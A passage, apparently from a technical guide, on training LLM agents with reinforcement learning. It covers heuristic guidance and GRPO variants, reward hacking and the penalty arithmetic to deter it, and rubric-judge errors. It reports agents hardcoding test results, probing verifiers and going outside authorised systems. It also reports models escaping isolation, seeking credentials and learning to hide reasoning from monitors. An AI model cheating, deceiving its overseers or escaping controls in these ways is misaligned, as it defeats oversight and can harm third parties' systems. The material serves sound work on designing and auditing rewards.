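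The price of this shortcut is bias. Suppose an agent can look for data in an encyclopedia or a database, and then answers at the next step. The encyclopedia leads to a right answer 50% of the time and the database 80%. The heuristic, which has rarely dealt with the database, estimates 0.6 for the encyclopedia and 0.3 for the database. Without discounting, the reshaped values of the two choices are

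$$0.6(1-\kappa) + 0.5\kappa \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3(1-\kappa) + 0.8\kappa$$

These are equal at $\kappa = 0.5$. For any lower value, the best policy for the reshaped task uses the encyclopedia, so more training reinforces the wrong choice. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise $\kappa$ toward 1 during training. They prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best policy for the original task is the sum of the agent's remaining mistakes on the reshaped task and the bias from changing the task. A small $\kappa$ makes the mistakes easier to remove, and setting $\kappa$ to 1 removes the bias.

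Only the differences between a heuristic's value estimates matter, so a heuristic can be far too pessimistic and still be useful. Cheng and colleagues show this with a row of ten states. The agent found the best route with $\kappa$ at 0.5 when it used the value estimates of a random policy, although that policy did badly. It went the wrong way when it used the estimates of a short-sighted policy, although that policy did better than the random one from the starting state.

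In a simulated reaching task with a sparse reward, the heuristic was the distance to the target. The agent using it learned much faster than an ordinary agent or one with potential-based shaping, both of which struggled. In four other simulations, the heuristic estimates were fitted to recorded attempts. Learning usually sped up there too, but the gain was small for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse solution.

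Plain GRPO can't use the shorter horizon, because the method needs a learner that estimates values for individual steps, such as Q-learning.

### Adding a successful attempt to the group

The most direct way to help GRPO is to add a solved example to a group that would otherwise contain only failures. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) call this mixed-policy GRPO. Each group has seven attempts by the learner and one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The method calculates the advantage as GRPO usually does, over all eight.

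If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the outside solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the learner mostly imitates. If four of the seven succeed, every success, including the outside one, gets +0.77. If all seven succeed, every advantage is 0, so the imitation stops. Yan and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in their experiments, which changes the sizes of these numbers but not their signs. Ye and colleagues' CARE-PO adds a successful attempt to each group in much the same way.

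Simple mixing had a drawback. The learner quickly picked up the parts of the outside solution that it already found likely and ignored the rest, which were the parts it most needed to learn. The cause is the size of the updates. For a token to which the learner gives probability $p$, the push toward that token is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. Yan and colleagues replace the factor $p$ in the training objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, and the push becomes proportional to

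$$p(1-p)\cdot\frac{0.1}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

The weight is 0.07 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.01$, so an unlikely token now gets slightly more weight than one with a probability of one half. Without this change, the mixed method improved quickly at first but ended up no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table gives average scores in percent for a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The other tests cover science and general knowledge.

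| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Mixed groups with the adjusted objective | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Mixing raised the mathematics score by 4.6 points without hurting the other scores, while both versions with a separate imitation stage lost about ten points or more in mathematics. On a set of hard problems, the reward of a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell to zero when it learned only from its own attempts, but rose steadily with mixed groups. Setlur and colleagues later compared mixing with their own method, PrefixRL, which scored over 10 points higher on competition problems. These comparisons did not involve tools, so it remains uncertain which method would do better for an agent with a hundred tool calls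 to imitate.

### Giving hints after a failure

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested hints on an agent that fixes bugs in real software. The agent first tries a task alone, and the project's own tests check the result. If the attempt fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, reads the error messages and writes a hint, such as a plan or the name of the file to change. The agent then tries again with the hint.

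Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a good and a bad attempt at the same task and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. When a hinted attempt passes the tests, Da and colleagues pair it with an earlier failure. The published algorithm stores this pair with the original task but without the hint, so the agent learns to solve the task without help.

Hints raised the average number of successes across 817 training tasks from 138 to 165. The next table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-72B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with tests.

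| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Imitating successes, including hinted ones | 16.8% |
| Imitating successes without hints | 20.8% |
| DPO without hints | 19.8% |
| DPO with hints | 22.4% |

The agent gained 10.4 of the 13 points without hints, although Da and colleagues call the hints critical. The remaining 2.6 points are smaller than the reported error of about ±3.6 on the final score. Better evidence for the hints is that their advantage grew to 4.2 points when the agent had 32 tries at each problem. Some of the training attempts also came from Claude itself, so part of the overall gain comes from imitating a stronger model. In the imitation experiments, hinted attempts made the agent worse, probably because it came to rely on the hint in its prompt.

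### When to keep the heuristic

Sometimes a scripted policy is good enough and training is unnecessary. Srinivasan's Stanford course project, *Learning When to Use Tools*, tested this in a small synthetic environment where a tiny neural network chose between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. When the network could see whether a task needed arithmetic, a lookup or both, the trained policy and a one-line rule that ran the matching tool both got every answer right. When Srinivasan hid the task type, the rule's accuracy fell to 71%, while the trained policy's stayed at 100%.

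The second result makes learning look a little better than it should. When the type was hidden, the rule always used the calculator, even though the type was still easy to infer. Arithmetic tasks contained numbers, lookup tasks contained names, and mixed tasks contained both. A slightly longer rule could have checked for these and presumably done as well as the trained policy. The comparison also comes from a single training run. It supports the modest conclusion that learning helps when nobody can write down how to choose the right action from the observation.

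When each call reduced the reward by 0.1, the trained policy had another advantage because it skipped the tools on easy tasks, which it could usually solve without them. It scored 0.894 after these deductions, compared with 0.870 for a rule that knew the true task type and always used the matching tools. But task difficulty was again visible, so a rule could have skipped the same calls. Unlike the rule, the trained policy could also learn to make calls to collect bonuses. When Srinivasan added a bonus of 0.1 for each useful call, it made 8.1 calls per task.

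Da and colleagues' results offer a less tidy comparison on real work. Their agent follows a simplified version of Agentless, a fixed workflow that first locates the faulty code and then rewrites it, instead of choosing its own sequence of steps. They kept this heuristic while training the model inside it. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 21.6% of the problems this way. A model of the same size from another project, SWE-Gym, chose its own steps in a harness called OpenHands and solved 20.6%. The training data differed, so this doesn't show that the workflow is better, but choosing its own steps evidently didn't give the SWE-Gym model a large advantage.

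Replacing the model made a much bigger difference. GPT-4o solved 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.8% in the full Agentless workflow, while the trained 72-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% in the simplified workflow. Some of the gap arises because the full workflow also tests several patches and picks one. Even so, a team in 2025 with access to a stronger model would probably have gained more by using it in the existing workflow than by training a weaker model.

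A designer can use the training reward to decide whether to replace a heuristic script with a trained agent. Suppose the script answers 70% of questions with three calls each, and the agent answers 75% with eight. With a reward of 1 per correct answer and a penalty of 0.02 per call, the script averages 0.64 and the agent 0.59, so the script should stay until the penalty falls below 0.01. If the script's failures are easy to detect, it can also run first and pass them to the agent. Suppose the agent solves half of those failures with eight calls each. Together they answer 85% of questions with an average of 5.4 calls, for an average reward of 0.74. This works when the script crashes, but not when it returns a plausible wrong answer.

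### How a heuristic can hold the agent back

An agent that learns from a guide may keep the guide's biases. If the script always goes to the encyclopedia, the learner takes over only on encyclopedia pages and gets no practice with the database. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pass on such biases, and that learning from a bad guide can be slower than exploring at random. They give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which leaves the learner stuck at the entrance until the guide's share of the attempt has shrunk.

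Learners do sometimes abandon the heuristic. Setlur and colleagues tracked one problem where more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem. At first, the model used that theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using a theorem of Dirichlet grew from under 2%. The model made the same switch when it solved the problem without an opening. It could switch because it occasionally tried Dirichlet's theorem and earned a reward for it. A learner that never tries the database can't find out whether using it would earn more reward.

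The success rate on a single try can hide this problem. Suppose one policy solves each of ten tasks 20% of the time, while another always solves four of them and never solves the other six. The second policy's single-try success rate is 40%, twice the first's. But with 32 tries per task, the first solves practically all ten tasks and the second still solves only four. If training raises the single-try score while the score over many tries stalls or falls, the agent is getting more reliable at what it could already do and may be losing alternatives. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, when models were trained to imitate solutions before reinforcement learning, their success rate over 64 tries started to fall after about 100 training steps. With PrefixRL, the success rate over 32 tries kept improving.

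The share of groups in which every attempt fails is also worth tracking, but only on tasks attempted without the guide, an opening or a hint, because such help automatically lowers the share. A fall in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, is an earlier but less specific warning. Entropy fell sharply after imitation, but in Yan and colleagues' experiments it also dropped to almost zero after about 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning without a heuristic.

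None of these measurements identifies the route that the agent is missing. To find it, the designer can force the first step. If the research agent opens the encyclopedia in 95% of attempts, the harness can open the database for it in a few hundred others and let it continue. If the agent succeeds more often from there, the heuristic has kept it from a better route. If it does worse, the database may still be better for an agent that has practised with it, so the designer should train on some of these forced starts before ruling it out. With Cheng and colleagues' method, the designer can more simply raise $\kappa$ to 1, continue training and see whether the agent's preferred route changes.

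## Testing whether the reward pays for cheating

An agent working on the Baltic question might find a copy of the developer's answer file online and submit the country listed there. The program that checks answers would give this attempt a 1, the same reward as honest research. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a training reward unhackable if increasing its average can never reduce the average true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A reward that only checks the answer does not meet this definition. Suppose one policy finds the right answer through research on 50% of questions, while another does so on only 30% but copies the answer on a further 40%. The second policy's average reward is 0.7 and the first's is 0.5, so training favours the policy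 that is worse at research.

### How large a penalty has to be

The incentive to cheat is strongest when the agent can't do the task honestly. Under a success-only reward, the agent gets 0 if it admits failure or is caught cheating, and 1 if it cheats undetected. Cheating therefore never earns less than admitting failure, and it earns more on average unless detection is perfect.

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $D$ for a detected cheat and pays $a$ for an honest admission. If the chance of detection is $q$, cheating earns less on average than admitting failure when

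$$(1-q) - qD < a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D > \frac{1-q-a}{q}$$

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if admission earns 0 | Penalty must exceed, if admission earns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 17 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 |

Better detection helps far more than rewarding admissions. It is also safer than a huge penalty, because detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest successes and the penalty is 4, an honest success earns 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 on average. With a penalty of 19, the average falls to zero.

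In the coding experiments in *hacktrace* (2026), one penalty was so small that cheating was still the best choice on problems with no honest way to pass the visible tests. A detector scored each attempt for signs of cheating, and the reward fell in proportion to the score. At a low penalty weight, a cheating attempt that passed the tests still received a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. In runs with a weight of 10, cheating fell to 0.3% of attempts with the first detector and 1.2% with the second. The second detector deducted an average of 2.0 points from honest attempts, yet the share of honest passes was 23.6%, compared with 26.0% for the first, a difference that could be due to chance. A deduction that lowers the reward for all honest attempts about equally may do little harm, since it hardly changes how they rank against one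 another.

Under GRPO, even a penalty above the threshold may fail to discourage cheating. Suppose one of four attempts at an impossible task cheats and the other three admit failure. The cheat's advantage is +1.73 if it goes undetected and −1.73 if the detector catches it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size, so a penalty of 400 has the same effect as a penalty of 4. With a 20% chance of detection, the cheat's advantage averages 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = +1.04, so training favours cheating at any penalty. If two of the four cheat, the average is still above +0.4. The thresholds in the table apply again in variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

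### Paying for admission makes the agent give up

Agents are poor judges of their own work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 526 failures by coding agents on very long software tasks and found a weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of them. An agent therefore can't count on trying every task and admitting failure only afterwards, because when it fails it will often submit a wrong answer in good faith and earn 0.

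If admitting failure earns 0.1, giving up at once earns more on average than trying any task the agent solves less than 10% of the time. If it earns 0.5, giving up earns more on every task the agent solves less than half the time, which includes most of the tasks it could still learn from. A penalty of 0.01 per call raises these thresholds. When trying takes 20 calls, the agent needs a success rate above 30% for trying to earn more than an admission worth 0.1, and above 70% for one worth 0.5.

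Under GRPO, even a tiny reward for admitting failure can still encourage the agent to give up. If all the other attempts in the group submit wrong answers, the size of the reward cancels when GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, as the size of a per-call penalty does. Giving up then gets the same large advantage as a lone success would. One solution is to reward admissions of failure only on tasks that the designer has deliberately made impossible. The agent then gains by admitting failure when it has evidence that a task can't be done, but not merely because the task is hard.

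### A price on calls makes cheating more attractive

If tool calls don't reduce the reward, an agent that can reliably do a task has no reason to cheat. Suppose success earns 1 and each call deducts 0.01. An honest success that takes 20 calls then earns 0.80, while an undetected cheat that takes 4 calls earns 0.96. With a 10% chance of detection, the cheat still averages 0.86. Unless detected cheating carries an extra penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 16% before honest work earns more on average.

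A cheat could realistically take four calls instead of 20. Desai and colleagues found that attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. If calls fell in the same proportion, the cheat would take one to nine calls and earn a reward of 0.91 to 0.99.

The per-call penalty also favours detected cheats over longer honest failures. A detected cheat after 4 calls earns −0.04, while an honest failure after 20 earns −0.20. In a group with three honest successes and one undetected cheat, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +1.73 and each honest success −0.58, however small the penalty. Methods that compare each correct attempt with the one that used the fewest calls have the same weakness, since an undetected cheat lowers that baseline just as a lucky guess does.

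### What agents did on long software tasks

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of a chat service. Desai and colleagues estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

A judge model then read every trajectory and rated how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier or reading a solution file. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the verifier, but none of these attempts earned any reward.

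| Model | Attempts | Took a step towards an exploit | Submitted an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
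| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The share of failures caused by reward hacking also varied with the harness. Among the failures that Desai and colleagues sorted by cause, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in OpenAI's own harness and 57% in an open-source one.

Some agents cheated only after a lot of honest work. One worked on the C compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on part of the language and hardcoded the results needed to pass the visible tests. Another decided after about 25 steps that its task wasn't feasible and began planning a way around the verifier.

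The zero is good news about this set of tasks, but it isn't conclusive, because an exploit that got past both the verifier and the judge would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds because the audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace. The tasks were also unusually well protected against cheating. Before release, the developers told agents to look for exploits and fixed the 12 that they found. Ordinary training tasks are rarely checked this carefully, and Desai and colleagues cite a study that found exploitable verifiers in more than 15% of tasks across five command-line task sets.

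If a developer used the same score as a training reward, catching every cheat would not be enough to discourage cheating. A caught exploit and an honest failure both score 0, so an agent that cannot succeed honestly loses no reward by trying to cheat.

### The scoring of OpenAI's July 2026 test

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Brad Knox, who led the review of self-driving rewards described earlier, examined the test's scoring with two co-authors. According to Financiarul, a Romanian news site relaying a Fortune article, their main finding was that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. An attempt to cheat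 therefore carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The explanation is plausible because it matches the incentive in the arithmetic above, but the analysis doesn't test whether a different score would have changed the agents' behavior. The test was also an evaluation rather than training, so its score could influence the agents only through what they expected it to be, presumably because earlier training had taught them to pursue such scores. The newsletter EHO Musings includes this qualification, noting that a declaration of failure earned nothing "at least in every agent's estimation".

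Agents sometimes seem to think about whether they will be caught. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models wrote code for tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet followed the specification without being told to, and the other five models followed the tests. Agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating episodes, and considered whether anyone would catch them in 35%. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27%.

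Stating a penalty in the prompt might therefore help even without further training. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in all ten attempts at a machine-learning task, but in only three of ten when the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. Politer requests have done less. In a METR test reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left a model's cheating rate at 80%, and asking it to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. Both tests are small, and a warning that works on one model may not work on another.

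### What an agent learns from tasks it can exploit

Even a few exploitable tasks may do harm. Two studies by Anthropic suggest that an agent trained on them can learn something broader than how to exploit those tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes that let it earn rewards for work it hadn't done. According to Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), the model learned to use the loopholes, and in simulated cybersecurity exercises it then escaped from an isolated environment and tried to obtain credentials. Financiarul adds that in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. The study shows that cheating can spread from programming to other work, but because Anthropic built the training tasks to produce cheating, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

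Anthropic's earlier study, from November 2025, also found that cheating spread to other harmful behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats would have missed the behaviour in the complex tasks, which are the kind agents do.

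Telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable worked better. The model then isn't learning to break a rule, and the developer still finds out which tasks the model can exploit. Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why this works and that later work has found gaps in it.

He also cites the Qwen developers' finding that penalising specific patterns of cheating reduces it without eliminating it. One reason may be that the chance of detection can fall during training. When a monitor that reads the model's reasoning becomes part of the reward, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. If the chance of detection falls from 20% to 5%, the penalty has to rise from more than 4 to more than 19 to have the same effect.

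### Whether stronger models cheat more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three reports on the question. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for Claude models, but SpecBench found that they cheat less. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model released in mid-2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

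Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are for each model. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model gets stuck less often and so has less reason to cheat, but when it does get stuck, it can find more ways to cheat. Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that hadn't cheated on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A fair comparison would match task difficulty to each model, so that all the models solve about the same share of their tasks honestly.

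Newer results don't suggest that cheating has to increase with ability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

The rates depend heavily on the test, though. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and the next most honest model had a rate of 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the tasks contain planted answer files that the instructions don't explicitly forbid using, so some people might not count every use of them as cheating. In an earlier round, Claude Fable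 5.1 cheated on 5% of the game tasks and on all the tasks that asked for complex reports or factual answers. A developer can't use a published rate to predict how often an agent will cheat on new training tasks.

### Checks before training

The easiest check is to run a few constructed attempts through the scoring program. SWE-Marathon accepted a task only if a human-written solution passed and an agent that did nothing failed. A designer can add an attempt that honestly admits failure and one that cheats in a way the detector is known to catch, then make sure the honest attempt scores higher once the penalties for tool calls are included.

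The next step is to give the untrained agent tasks that it can't complete honestly. Any pass is then either a cheat or a fault in the verifier. Ordinary tasks may not reveal cheating, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates. Gray Swan gave the Beam model a security exercise that restricted it to an authorised set of systems. The model stayed within those limits in all five attempts when a solution existed there, but went outside them in four out of five when none did.

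Five attempts are too few to rule out a problem. An agent that cheats 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not cheating in any of them. If the agent cheats in 5% of attempts, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one cheat, and 60 attempts have a 95% chance. Running a second agent with explicit instructions to find exploits, as SWE-Marathon did, also helps, because during training the first agent may discover an exploit that it would hardly ever have tried before.

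Hidden tests show whether the agent has solved the task or only satisfied the tests it could see. In SWE-Marathon, most tasks give the agent some visible tests and keep stricter ones for the final score. One agent wrote a program that recognised the visible test cases instead of applying the rules they were meant to test. The program failed because the verifier rebuilt its tests from the specification before scoring. The agent must not be able to read or change the hidden tests, or it could cheat on those too.

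If an agent passes 80% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones, the gap is a reason to look at its work, but it doesn't prove the agent cheated. For example, another SWE-Marathon agent passed more than 34,000 tests in its own version of the test program and then failed the official one, simply because its version accepted some cases it should have rejected.

Finally, someone should read the highest-scoring trajectories, because training will reinforce them. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, which a summary of scores would not have shown.

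Successes that used unusually few tokens are a good place to start looking for cheating, because exploits tend to use few. But low token use is only a reason to check, since on one SWE-Marathon task the successful attempts used about a quarter as many tokens as the failed ones. In a long trajectory, the steps after a run of failures deserve the closest reading. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured a pattern in a Qwen model's internal activations that indicates a task is going badly. On this measure, attempts that ended in cheating began to differ from honest failures about five turns before the cheat.

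If 10% of successes are cheats, a random sample of 30 successes has a 96% chance of including at least one. When a reader finds one, fixing the task is usually better than adding a penalty, because a fix doesn't depend on catching the next attempt. The designer should then rerun the checks, since an agent that loses one shortcut may find another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes keeping a few easily exploited problems in the evaluation set as "canaries", to give early warning of cheating during training, but leaves open whether they work.

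## Writing a reward when no program can check the result

A program can't check the quality of a report on electricity use around the Baltic the way it can check the name of a country. Designers usually have a language model, called a judge model, score such work against a rubric, and they train the agent on the score. The reward may be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important.

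### From criteria to a number

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something the work should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion holds. Suppose the agent writes a one-page report on the Baltic question and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fastest-growing country and gives the rate | 5 | Yes | 5 |
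| Cites sources for both the electricity and the population figures | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains at least two causes of the growth | 3 | No | 0 |
| Mentions gaps in the data | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Makes a claim that its sources don't support | −6 | No | 6 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

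Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise. The report earns 17 of 20 points, or 0.85.

A judge that gives one overall mark might give 7 out of 10 both to this report and to one that explains the causes well but invents a figure. On the rubric, the second report scores 14 of 20 points, or 0.70, and the designer can see why. To penalize invented figures more, the designer can raise the weight on that criterion.

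Under this formula, a blank report earns 6 points, or 0.30, because it makes no unsupported claims. A report that gets the country right, makes one unsupported claim and does nothing else earns only 0.25. An agent that is still bad at the task could therefore learn to submit nothing, which is tool avoidance again. The designer can prevent this by giving points for avoiding errors only to reports that answer the question.

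The rubric also doesn't measure anything that isn't on its list. A forty-page version of the same report would still score 0.85, and so would one that nobody could follow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term compression for this problem, where very different pieces of work get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easiest to produce.

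### When the judge gives credit by mistake

To separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One model judged the answers during training. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the two scores therefore came from the judges.

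The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last check were rejected by all three panel members.

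With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because one panel vote was enough to count a credit as valid. The rise under the weak judge makes sense because training reinforces whatever the judge credits, including answers it credits by mistake. Even a small mistake can cause a large update because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

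The most common mistake, which accounted for 33% of the 53,447 wrong credits, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In the Baltic example, a report that cites a source for electricity but none for population should earn 0.65, but a careless judge would give it 0.85. Judges also credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting each two-part criterion into two would be an easy precaution, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

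A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They put the rubric in its prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising until near the end, so it gave no sign of when to stop. But the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits.

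### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better judge didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Training with the weak judge did more harm, and in science the model trained with the strong judge came closer to the original model. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original in all four runs.

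Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also got longer and contained more false claims.

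*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the same collection of rubrics. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. The 16 criteria include a brief, direct statement, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the use of two technical names for the injury twice each. One sentence would probably satisfy a parent, but it would fail most of the criteria.

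Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation a correlation because they didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric. They also ran each setting only once, and the judges without a rubric are still language models with their own preferences. But those preferences are unlikely to explain the fall in factual correctness. Testing on another rubric may not reveal the problem either. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where 76% of the weight also rewards answers for including particular content.

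### Dropping criteria at random

If the same criteria count at every training step, a model can learn one template that satisfies many of them, such as opening every answer with a list. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

On average, this doesn't change what training favours. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an attempt's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above the group's average. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the attempt's lead over the group, before GRPO rescales it, has

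$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one attempt leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 2 points, but their variances are 4 and 1. A shortcut that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gets a noisier signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

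GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to unfamiliar questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, in percent.

| Model | Medical, none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science, none dropped | 30% | 50% |
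|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly convincing, because dropout helped in all six comparisons. The medical gains are much less certain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and when Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter model's medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erases the gain. Dropout also only slows the decline in scores. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, and with half the criteria dropped, the score still fell 16.4 points.

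Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria are near copies and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical setting with repeated runs, but block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair of runs there.

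### Adding criteria in stages

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) start with one criterion and add another every 100 training steps. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. They chose 100 steps because models trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on it, but their stories as a whole got worse after about step 100.

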